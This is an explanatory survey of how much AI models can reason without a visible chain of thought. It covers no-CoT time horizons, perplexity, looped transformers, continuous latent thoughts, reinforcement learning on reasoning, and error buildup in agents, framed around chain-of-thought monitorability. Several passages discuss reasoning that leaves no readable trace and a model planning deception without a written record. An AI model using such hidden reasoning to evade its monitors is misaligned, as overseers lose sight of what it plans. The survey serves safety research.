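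Greenblatt estimates that repetition lengthens the time horizon of models able to use it by about 0.4 doublings, a factor of 2<sup>0.4</sup>, or about 1.3. A three-minute horizon would become about four minutes, which is a small gain compared with the difference between generations of models.

### The jump with GPT-6 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, reported a much larger change on December 2, 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. The models AISI had tested earlier could solve only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes at most. AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) together with a technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and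 colleagues (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 gives the main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

Both numbers are estimates of how hard the problems are, not how long the model ran. At Greenblatt's rate of one doubling every nine months, going from 6 minutes to 40 would have taken about two years. But the two studies rated difficulty separately, so their minutes may not be equivalent.

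The Astra post reached a similar figure from a wider range of tasks, but with a good deal of guesswork. Its testers ran the model on 37 sets of tasks, 31 of which needed only a short answer. For the short-answer tasks, a fitted curve crossed 50% at two and a half hours. That point is poorly determined because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets, and a curve fitted to such high scores hardly falls over the range of the data.

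The testers then added ten imaginary sets of tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail every one. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour. Overall, they judged that the horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. They noted that AISI's estimate at the time, based on mathematics alone, was 30 minutes.

A reader objected that the testers had only assumed the added failures, and that this had changed the answer. The testers replied that Astra already did badly on some short puzzles and would surely fail at longer ones. That is plausible, but the size of the correction depends on how many imaginary tasks they add. With one set of these tasks instead of ten, the typical estimate is above an hour.

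The 80% time horizon depends much less on this choice. It is about 1 minute without the imaginary tasks and 1.5 minutes with them. The fitted curve is very shallow, with h = 18.7 minutes and s = 0.554. After correction for guessing, the success rate on this curve is 84% for one-minute tasks and 26% for two-hour tasks, so Astra isn't reliable on all tasks shorter than its 19-minute horizon.

Pooling the tasks also hides very large differences between them. These are some of Astra's results on short-answer tasks where its success varied enough to estimate a horizon:

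| Task | Accuracy | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 77% | 24 minutes | 17 to 41 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual patterns) | 55% | 5.7 minutes | 2.6 minutes to 1.6 hours |
| Sudoku | 31% | 1.5 minutes | 1.3 to 1.7 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 78% | 1.2 minutes | 50 seconds to 2.1 minutes |
| Crosswords | 24% | 28 seconds | 23 to 34 seconds |
| Tower of London (moving objects to reach a target arrangement) | 70% | 17 seconds | 14 to 23 seconds |
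| KenKen (number grids with arithmetic clues) | 15% | 15 seconds | 7 to 25 seconds |

The median horizon over all 16 usable sets is only 2 to 3 minutes. The mathematics problems appear to come from Greenblatt's collection, on which Opus 4.5 scored 45%. He chose problems that a typical AIME participant could solve in 1 to 10 minutes, so a 24-minute horizon is beyond most of the data used to estimate it.

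Filler such as counting to 500 still raised Astra's score on these problems by about 12 points, to nearly 90%. A test that gives the question only once therefore underestimates what the model can do without reasoning in text. But on a numerical test about strategic scheming, counting to ten lowered Astra's accuracy by 14 points.

### Better prediction of text

OpenAI researchers studied the causes of rising no-CoT capability in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They found that it improves with lower perplexity in the base model and with some changes in architecture. A base model is the network as it stands after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict a large body of text. Perplexity measures how well it predicts. If the model gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities p<sub>1</sub>, …, p<sub>N</sub>, its average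 loss is

L = −(1/N) (ln p<sub>1</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>),

and its perplexity is e<sup>L</sup>. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Because a lower loss always means a lower perplexity, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats the two as equivalent. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and he proposes perplexity as a common measure of progress across companies.

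It makes sense that better prediction would improve answers given at once, because much pretraining text contains results without the working behind them. To predict what follows "17 × 23 =", the network has to arrive at 391 without writing out the steps. Reinforcement learning on long written reasoning instead rewards writing text that helps later passes, which doesn't necessarily improve what a single pass can do.

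OpenAI's history fits this fairly well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the company's published figures changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that its progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training and from the move to reasoning models. In Greenblatt's arithmetic tests without filler, GPT-4o scored 15.0%, GPT-4.1 15.8% and GPT-5.1 15.7%. Only GPT-5.1 is a reasoning model, but it did no better than GPT-4.1 when it could not write. According to Mowshowitz, pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and there was a very large change between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

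GPT-5.2 fits this pattern less well. It scored 25.0% on the same arithmetic, well above GPT-5.1, although its perplexity was close to GPT-4's. So perplexity can't explain every difference between models, even within one company.

Perplexity also depends on how the software divides text into tokens, which can make comparisons between models misleading. If one model reads a word as two tokens and gives each a probability of one in four, and another reads it as a single token and gives it one in sixteen, they predict the word equally well. But the first has a perplexity of 4 and the second has a perplexity of 16. OpenAI changed its tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published graph may not correct for this. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges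 that it measured perplexity on only a small amount of text.

In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with its capability without chain of thought, and asks every leading developer to publish this relationship for its models. A correlation across released models cannot isolate the cause, because newer models tend to differ from older ones in size, data and design at the same time.

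### Sending vectors back through the network

The architectural changes that matter most here allow latent recurrence, in which a model feeds internal vectors back to its lower layers without first turning them into tokens.

A looped transformer reuses some of its layers to do more computation within a single token. The first few layers turn the text into vectors, and a middle block of layers processes them. The network then sends the block's output back through the same block several times, with the same weights. The last layers turn the final vectors into a prediction of the next token. Each round can use the previous round's results, so looping adds steps in sequence, which filler cannot do.

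Geiping, McLeish and colleagues built a model of this kind with 3.5 billion parameters, described in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). It has two layers before the loop, four inside it and two after it. With 32 rounds, a vector passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores the weights of only eight. It did better on reasoning tests with more rounds, up to about the computation that an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters would use.

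*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion on a wide range of tests. In controlled experiments, looping made a network better at combining facts but did not let it store more of them. We would expect this if storage depends on the number of weights and the length of a calculation depends on how often the network applies them.

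With continuous thoughts, the recurrence runs from one position to the next. The model uses the vector from its final layer as the next input instead of sampling a token. After several such steps, it returns to producing text. Each step can pass on more information than a token could, and can lengthen the chain of computation without producing anything a person can read.

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced this method in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). They trained GPT-2, a small model, on written solutions, then gradually replaced written steps with continuous thoughts. On the GSM8K word problems, the model solved 16.5% when trained to answer directly, 34.1% with continuous thoughts and 42.9% with written reasoning. On a logic test that required searching a network of statements for a valid path, it scored 97.0% with continuous thoughts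 and 77.5% with written reasoning. The researchers suggest that one vector can represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written step commits the model to one of them.

These experiments used small models, so their gains may not carry over to the largest systems. A looped transformer with a fixed number of rounds still has a fixed depth, so the limits on a single pass apply to it as inputs grow. Continuous thoughts have no such fixed limit. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* defines a specific version of opaque serial depth that companies could report for their designs.

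Press reports suggest that a leading commercial model, OpenAI's Astra, already uses latent recurrence. Before Astra's release, Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune that OpenAI had used a new method to make the model more efficient, which worried safety researchers (*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*). draganover cites a report by The Information that Astra is a looped transformer.

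If so, extra rounds may account for part of the jump in Astra's ability to answer without a chain of thought, but the test results can't confirm it. Astra made no errors on chains of up to ten lookups, which a looped network could handle easily, but so could an ordinary network with enough layers. Outsiders also can't separate the effect of looping from that of better pretraining, since OpenAI's perplexity figures improved greatly before the GPT-6 models.

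### Memorized methods and other kinds of thinking

A model that answers correctly without reasoning may have memorized the answer. When Greenblatt first tried well-known collections of contest problems, Opus 4.5 answered 80% to 90% correctly without reasoning, and did as well on hard problems as on easy ones. A model that was working out the answers should have done worse on the hard problems, so he discarded those collections. He built a new one mainly from MATHCOUNTS, an American middle-school competition, and little-known Hungarian contests. Accuracy on this collection fell smoothly as the problems got harder. He believes that most of these problems still appear in the models' training data, but usually without the answer beside them.

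This check can detect memorized answers, but it is much worse at detecting memorized methods. The octopus problem has a standard solution. The first tentacle has seven possible partners, the next free one has five, then three, then one, and 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105. A student who has to work out this method may need several minutes, while one who already knows it needs seconds. A model that has read thousands of similar solutions is like the second student, yet the problem counts as three or four minutes of work. The palindrome problem requires going through cases, so recalling a familiar formula helps less. A problem that takes people 40 minutes could therefore require a long calculation, or a short one using a method that people rarely remember.

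Greenblatt also cautions that his problems involve a lot of arithmetic. Filler and repetition helped on word problems too, but he could not rule out that they helped only with the arithmetic in those problems.

Astra's results give little evidence that a model with a horizon of 40 minutes can plan for 40 minutes without leaving a written record. Astra's horizon was 17 seconds on the Tower of London, a standard psychological test of planning in which people must work out a sequence of moves before making them. It also did poorly on Sudoku and KenKen, where a solver often has to try a possibility, follow its consequences and go back. These puzzles are artificial, though, and a plan to deceive someone may need fewer exact steps than a number grid. To find out how far a model can plan without writing, researchers would have to test planning directly, on tasks that have measured human times and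 that the model can't solve by recalling a familiar method.

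## What longer written reasoning adds

Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on Greenblatt's competition problems roughly doubled when it reasoned in writing. A gain of that size requires training as well as the ability to write. Developers train models to use their own text, mainly by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

### Rewarding chains that reach the right answer

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the reinforcement learning procedure in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The model reads a problem and writes a chain of thought followed by an answer. A program compares the answer with the known one, or runs the model's code on a set of tests, and returns a reward of 1 or 0 without grading the steps in the chain of thought.

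With a common algorithm called GRPO, the model writes a group of chains for the same problem. Each chain then gets an advantage,

A = (r − m) / s,

where r is the chain's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of eight chains are right, m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each right chain has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the right chains more likely and those of the wrong chains less likely, in proportion to the advantage. A useless token in a right chain gets as much credit as a decisive one. Over many problems, though, the tokens that help turn up more often in right chains than in wrong ones, so they gain probability.

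Training that rewards only the final answer can still favor sound reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove this on the assumption that a sound chain of reasoning is more likely than an unsound one to end in the right answer. Suppose a fifth of the chains are sound, and sound chains reach the right answer 90% of the time, compared with 10% for unsound ones. The mean reward is then 0.26. The expected advantage, which is the reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, is 1.46 for a sound chain and −0.36 for an unsound one. The difference shrinks when answers are easy to guess, because unsound chains then reach the right answer nearly as often.

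If all the chains in a group fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out that the model therefore gets no signal from the problems it most needs to learn from.

### How training changes the text

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with 4 billion parameters, with a version they had trained by reinforcement learning. On 120 AIME problems, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. The average response doubled from 3,248 to 6,504 tokens, and "Wait" appeared 5.7 times per response instead of 0.3. The trained model consistently opened with "Alright, I have this problem…" and then restated the question, while the base model often started calculating immediately.

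*Primitives and Paths* (2026) lists four habits that earlier research linked to successful training of this kind: checking a result, going back after a mistake, splitting a problem into smaller goals, and working backward from the goal. Base models already have these habits to some degree. Yue and colleagues give an example in which the base model Qwen2.5-7B works on an AIME problem about 900 residents and four kinds of possessions. The model first gets a negative number of residents, writes that this is impossible, and starts again. It then gets 900 = 1924, writes that there is still an error, tries a different approach, and reaches the correct answer, 73.

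To find out which of the trained model's choices matter, Zhang and colleagues ran both models on the same growing text. Where the models' most likely next tokens differed, they used the trained model's choice. Everywhere else, they sampled from the base model. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but the resulting chains were nearly as accurate as those it wrote alone.

| Source of the tokens | Accuracy |
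|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model after a forced opening, "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's own top choice wherever the models differ | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice wherever the models differ | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

"Alright" contains no information about the problem, yet it accounts for about a third of the gain. It probably makes longer, more careful writing more likely. Most of the remaining gain came from later choices. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce this gain, so the trained model must have learned something about when to check and what to do next.

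The trained model read the whole text at every position to make its choice, and each token it supplied affected everything the base model wrote afterward. The 4% therefore doesn't show that training changed very little.

### Accuracy at different lengths

Comparing a model's long answers with its short ones is a poor way to measure what length adds, because models write more on problems that are hard for them. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues) tested nine models released in 2024 and early 2025 and found that an unusually long answer sometimes meant the model was struggling. Comparing different models is not much better. DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within three points of each other on AIME 2025, but R1 used at least five times as many tokens.

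A better test varies the length of the reasoning within one model. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a method called *budget forcing* that does this while the model writes. To shorten the reasoning, the software inserts the marker that ends it, and the model has to give its best answer so far. To lengthen it, the software blocks that marker and adds "Wait". Accuracy rose clearly with the number of reasoning tokens, and the trend continued to some extent when the software blocked the marker two, four or six times.

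Part of such a rise occurs because an unfinished chain scores zero. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 models trained by reinforcement learning with the reasoning models they started from. The main starting models finished only 12% to 65% of their physics solutions with limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, but 82% to 93% with 16,000. On the problems where training had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the starting models scored 44% at that limit and the trained models scored 68%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80% on the same problems without further training.

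Training that lengthens the reasoning can lower accuracy when output length is limited, because the model finishes fewer answers. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B finished 65% of its answers within about 2,000 tokens, compared with 98% for the model it was trained from. Some of the extra text also does nothing useful. After Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems, it used half as many words such as "wait" and "actually", but its accuracy stayed the same on problems it finished both before and after training.

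### One long chain or many short ones

A developer can also spend the same number of tokens on many short chains, written independently, and choose among their answers. If each chain is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of k chains is right is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

If each reasoning chain has a 1% chance of solving a problem, a model needs 69 chains for an even chance that at least one succeeds, but at 0.01% it needs 6,931. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) explains that this is why repeated sampling levels off once it has solved the easier problems.

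Sampling many chains also requires a way to pick out the right answer. Without an external check, the usual method is a majority vote, which works only if the right answer is the most common one. If each chain has a 30% chance of giving the right answer and a 45% chance of giving the same wrong one, sampling more chains makes the vote more likely to pick the wrong answer.

A long chain has the advantage over many short ones when each step depends on the one before. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) proved that for some problems about whether points in a network are connected, one long chain can do as much as exponentially many short ones. Suppose a route has 20 forks, and every wrong turn eventually leads to a dead end. A chain too short to explore has to guess at each fork, and gets all 20 right about once in a million attempts. A longer chain can follow a branch,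 record that it leads nowhere, return and take the other, so it needs at most 20 detours. In terms of complexity theory, taking a majority vote over many short chains makes the computation wider but adds almost no depth, because the vote is only one more level of majority gates.

Experiments mostly support the view that longer written reasoning helps. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared two methods on five open models and three reasoning benchmarks, using the same number of tokens for each method. Chains that built on earlier attempts beat a vote among independent chains in 95.6% of configurations. Building on earlier attempts includes some revision, so the comparison tests more than length.

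*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on long tasks that require many correct steps. The paper sampled one direct answer from Gemma 3 for each token its written reasoning would have used, then took a vote among the answers. This did only slightly better than a single direct answer and much worse than written reasoning. The paper notes that voting has been far more competitive on mathematics and common-sense questions.

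Balachandran and colleagues tested the best case for repeated sampling, in which a perfect checker picks out any right answer among five attempts. On 3SAT, a puzzle in which true-or-false values must satisfy many conditions at once, GPT-4o rose from 13.0% to 35.1%, while the reasoning model o3-mini scored 96.1% in a single attempt. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o rose from 48.1% to 74.2%, close to o3-mini's 77.7%. The researchers take this narrow gap to suggest that a model trained to select its best answer could nearly match a reasoning model. But the result is weak evidence of hidden ability, because GPQA questions have four options and five random guesses would include the right one 76% of the time.

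The same number of tokens can also take different amounts of computation and time. In a model with Kaplan and colleagues' standard proportions and vectors of 8,192 numbers, one chain of 20,000 tokens takes about 9% more computation than ten chains of 2,000, because each pass attends to a longer text. The difference in time is larger, because a server can write the ten short chains in parallel and finish in about a tenth of the time.

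### Which parts of a chain matter

More text could help because of its content, or only because it gives the model more computation. Researchers can test this by changing the text and checking whether the answer changes.

In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cut chains of thought off at many points and had the model finish each truncated chain 128 times. They call the share of correct answers the potential of the text up to that point. If the potential rises from 20% to 70% over one sentence, that sentence contains a step that the model usually fails to produce. If the potential stays level over a passage, the model could have written that passage reliably, though it may still need the passage to continue.

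The potential already accounts for every way a chain might continue, so its average over all of a model's chains stays at the starting value. The average must rise when only chains that end correctly are included, so that rise doesn't show which tokens help. The useful information is where the potential rises and falls within an individual chain.

In one chain of thought on a geometry problem about a box, Qwen2.5-7B set up the equations correctly, but its chance of success dropped sharply when it tried a standard inequality that gives too weak a bound here. The chance recovered when the model wrote that two sides of the box were equal, and rose again when it found the root of a cubic equation. The last big rise came when it correctly completed a line of simple arithmetic that it usually got wrong, although it had just done harder arithmetic without trouble.

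These are the shares of correct chains on AIME 2024 problems that showed each pattern:

| Model | Steady rise | Sharp rise | Late jump from near zero | Sharp drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 62% | 14% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 46% | 6% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17% | 37% | 5% | 40% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (reasoning) | 15% | 55% | 10% | 41% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 36% | 36% | 0% | 18% |

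In these drops, writing more made success less likely, though the chain eventually recovered. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that reasoning models go off on such tangents more often than other models. Their table supports this only when reasoning models are compared with the Qwen2.5 models. But the two Llama models, which have no special training to reason, had drops in 33% and 40% of chains.

A late jump in the chance of a correct answer usually means that the model guessed. In one chain, Qwen3-0.6B wrote at length without measurably improving its chances, then gave the correct answer, "80", and wrote that its reasoning did not support it.

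The strongest evidence that content matters comes from giving one model reasoning written by another. Bachmann and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B the beginnings of reasoning chains written by much larger models. With as little as the first 20% of a chain, it solved problems it had previously failed. Text by Qwen3-32B, from the same family, helped most, but text by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b also helped, despite its very different style. For two models without special reasoning training, the researchers used the tidy solution that a strong model writes after reasoning. This is a less demanding test, because a solution written with the answer already known may state the key idea at the start.

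Levy and colleagues view reasoning tokens as stored state and raise the possibility that the tokens don't mean what they appear to, since they need to make sense only to the model that reads them back. A program could work just as well if it stored the Catalan numbers 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 as 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and subtracted 10 from each before using them. Similarly, "I need to reconsider this approach" might encode something other than doubt. If the useful information in ordinary chains were mostly in a private code, a model from another family could not make much use of it. The transplants with gpt-oss-20b therefore suggest that much of the benefit comes from the plain meaning of the text, though they can't rule out that some tokens also have a private use.

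In other interventions, models seem not to depend on what their written reasoning says. Bachmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which models were surprisingly robust to mistakes or altered symbols in their chains. Levy and colleagues cite studies in which models trained to write irrelevant reasoning still answered accurately. One explanation is that the models could solve those problems in one pass, so they could ignore errors in their written steps. If so, corrupting a chain is informative mainly on problems the model can't solve without written reasoning. Irrelevant text may also have helped as filler does.

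### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only to solve more reliably those it could already solve occasionally. Yue and colleagues tested this by counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts was right, a measure called pass@k. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems that were not in its training set:

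| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning nearly tripled the model's success rate on a single attempt but reduced the number of problems it could solve at all. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model's abilities limit what the trained model can do. But they found that distillation, which trains a model on reasoning written by a stronger one, raises the success rate at every number of attempts.

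Wen and colleagues object that pass@k counts right answers reached by wrong reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Wen's team had another model judge each chain of reasoning and counted an attempt only if both the chain and the answer were correct. By that measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Bachmann and colleagues also found that late guesses considerably inflate the pass@k scores of small Qwen models.

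Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem and checked chains by hand. They found at least one correct chain for five of six very hard AIME problems that the base model solved. Their standard may have been lenient. They print the chain about the 900 residents as an example of correct reasoning, but its final equation has 1924 instead of the correct sum, 2024, and 805 instead of 905. The answer is right only because the two errors cancel out.

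But guessing can't fully explain the pattern, because Yue and colleagues also found it in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes all the tests.

Yang's later comparison of 20 trained models supports the same conclusion. On physics problems, at the token limit used in each model's training, the average gain was 4.6 percentage points. Of these, 1.7 came from finishing within the limit, 2.6 from being right more often, and 0.3 from problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts. When Yang rechecked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, the result held for only 3.5%. However, most of the starting models had already learned from stronger models' written reasoning, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

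The best evidence for new abilities comes from artificial tasks, where researchers know what a model has already learned. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues first taught a model individual functions that transform strings of letters. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the result of another. The model learned to solve combinations it had not seen, including longer chains than any in its training. Ordinary next-token training on the same data did not achieve this. Yuan and colleagues report that on problems with three or more nested functions, the trained model kept a large lead even when both models had many attempts. They argue that the earlier negative results hold only for tasks on which the base model already succeeds fairly often.

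*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (2026) describes a small transformer whose entire pretraining data was known. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with far more attempts. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports types of programming problems that the original model never solved in many attempts. During training, the reward stayed near zero for a long time, then accuracy suddenly rose to almost 100%.

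Other experiments found no such learning. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem required both, and scored close to zero on problems that needed a new strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to combine steps from two-part problems to longer ones, but only if the model had first seen worked two-part examples. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning on chains of four string functions stayed below 3% accuracy. When the model first had supervised training on combined problems, it started at about 40% and reinforcement learning raised its accuracy to about 50%.

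Most of these results can be explained if the main obstacle is getting a first success. When every attempt fails, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing. Yuan and colleagues also found that training on single functions alone did not teach the model to combine them. A few two-step problems or worked examples make some attempts succeed, and reinforcement learning can then build on those. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues showed the model a teacher's solutions to only 20 problems at the edge of its ability, then continued with reinforcement learning. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning. Part of the improvement comes from the teacher, so the result doesn't show what a model could discover alone.

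It is also hard to tell a new ability from a more reliable one when a solution has many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that improving the individual steps can make whole solutions possible that were previously out of reach. If a base model gets each of 20 independent steps right half the time, it completes the solution about once in a million attempts, so a test with 256 attempts will almost certainly miss it. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, about one attempt in eight succeeds. This would look like a new ability in the test, even though the base model could in principle already produce the solution.

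## How errors build up over long chains

The multiplication that makes a 20-step solution rare for a weak base model also gives a general argument that long chains must fail. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and any mistake ruins the result, it completes n steps with probability p<sup>n</sup>. At 99% per step, its chance of success is about half after 69 steps and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000 steps.

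Autoregressive models generate each token from the ones before it, so they build on their earlier mistakes as well as their earlier results. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made this argument in a 2023 debate, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* uses the same assumptions to reach a more hopeful conclusion. Solving p<sup>n</sup> = s for n gives the number of steps that a model can complete with probability s:

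n = ln s / ln p.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it makes the chain a model can complete ten times as long. Halving the error rate doubles the length. So the formula sets no fixed limit on chain length, as long as models keep making fewer mistakes per step.

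The result also depends on what counts as a step. If every token were a step, a model would need 99.999% accuracy per token for a 90% chance of getting through a 10,000-token chain. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 90% of Greenblatt's competition problems with up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. It probably didn't choose the one right token every time, but most tokens in a chain could be different without causing an error.

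### A half-life for agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied this reasoning to agents, which are models that work on a task over many rounds with tools such as a command line. His data came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR had tested agents on 170 mostly technical tasks and measured each task's length by how long it took people.

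Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate, and it also describes radioactive decay. The chance of success on a task of length t is then

S(t) = (1/2)<sup>t/h</sup>,

where the half-life h is the agent's 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work therefore has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

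Under the formula, the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The best agent in the data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which is close enough given the noise in the data. The implied 99% horizon is only about 50 seconds.

Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents at the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes. People did better than a constant failure rate would imply. They succeeded on about half the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant rate would put their success at about 6% for 12-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%. This may be because people correct more of their mistakes, though Ord notes that the same pattern would appear if the data mixed stronger and weaker workers.

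### Whether the failure rate changes during a task

A constant rate fits newer agents less well. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). At a constant rate, its 80% horizon would be a little over an hour and a half, but METR estimated 27 minutes.

Success rates that fall this slowly with length could mean that agents fail less often as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes a later article in which Ord reached that conclusion and gave up the constant failure rate. But Zhao proves that such a curve cannot show whether they do, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same shape.

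Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task but only a 10% chance for a hard one. It then succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. The two-hour figure is well above the 25% that a single rate for all tasks would imply, even though the agent's failure rate stays constant within each task.

METR's tasks do vary in this way. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

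Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish a mixture of easy and hard tasks from a changing failure rate. If a task of length t has a constant failure rate z, one run succeeds with probability e<sup>−zt</sup>, and two runs both succeed with probability e<sup>−2zt</sup>, which is also the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. This equality holds for every z, so it also holds on average over the mixture. By the same logic, the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time should be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon.

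Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría, who analyzed METR's runs and found that the ordinary horizon was only 2.3 to 2.4 times this length. In Zhao's model, that would mean agents fail more often as a task goes on, the opposite of Ord's later conclusion.

This reading also assumes that the first hour of a long task is no harder than a one-hour task. Zhao tested this in four experiments that gave two open reasoning models tasks at two lengths with the same first steps. In every experiment, the models were less accurate on the shared steps when the task had twice as many steps. The longer lists of data in the prompt seem to have caused the largest part of the effect. If longer tasks are harder from the start, final results can make the failure rate seem to rise within a run when it doesn't.

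### Errors caused by rereading errors

To learn what happens within a run, researchers need to score every step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* did this with a running sum. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned whole numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to the total. The prompt supplied all the knowledge the task required, and there was nothing to plan, so the test isolated the model's ability to carry out instructions.

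Seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters took the test without writing any reasoning. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

Accuracy per turn also fell as a run went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. So the models were making new errors more often, not just carrying old ones forward.

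To find out why, the researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were right, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfectly accurate, while smaller models had lost some accuracy because of the length of the text alone. Accuracy fell in both small and large models as the share of errors rose.

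The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest it comes from training the model to continue a text in the most likely way, because a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

Self-conditioning cannot cause the first mistake in a run, because the model has no earlier errors to reread. It therefore doesn't change the chance of a flawless run, which is all p<sup>n</sup> gives. It matters in tasks where a few mistakes are acceptable, because each mistake makes later ones more likely.

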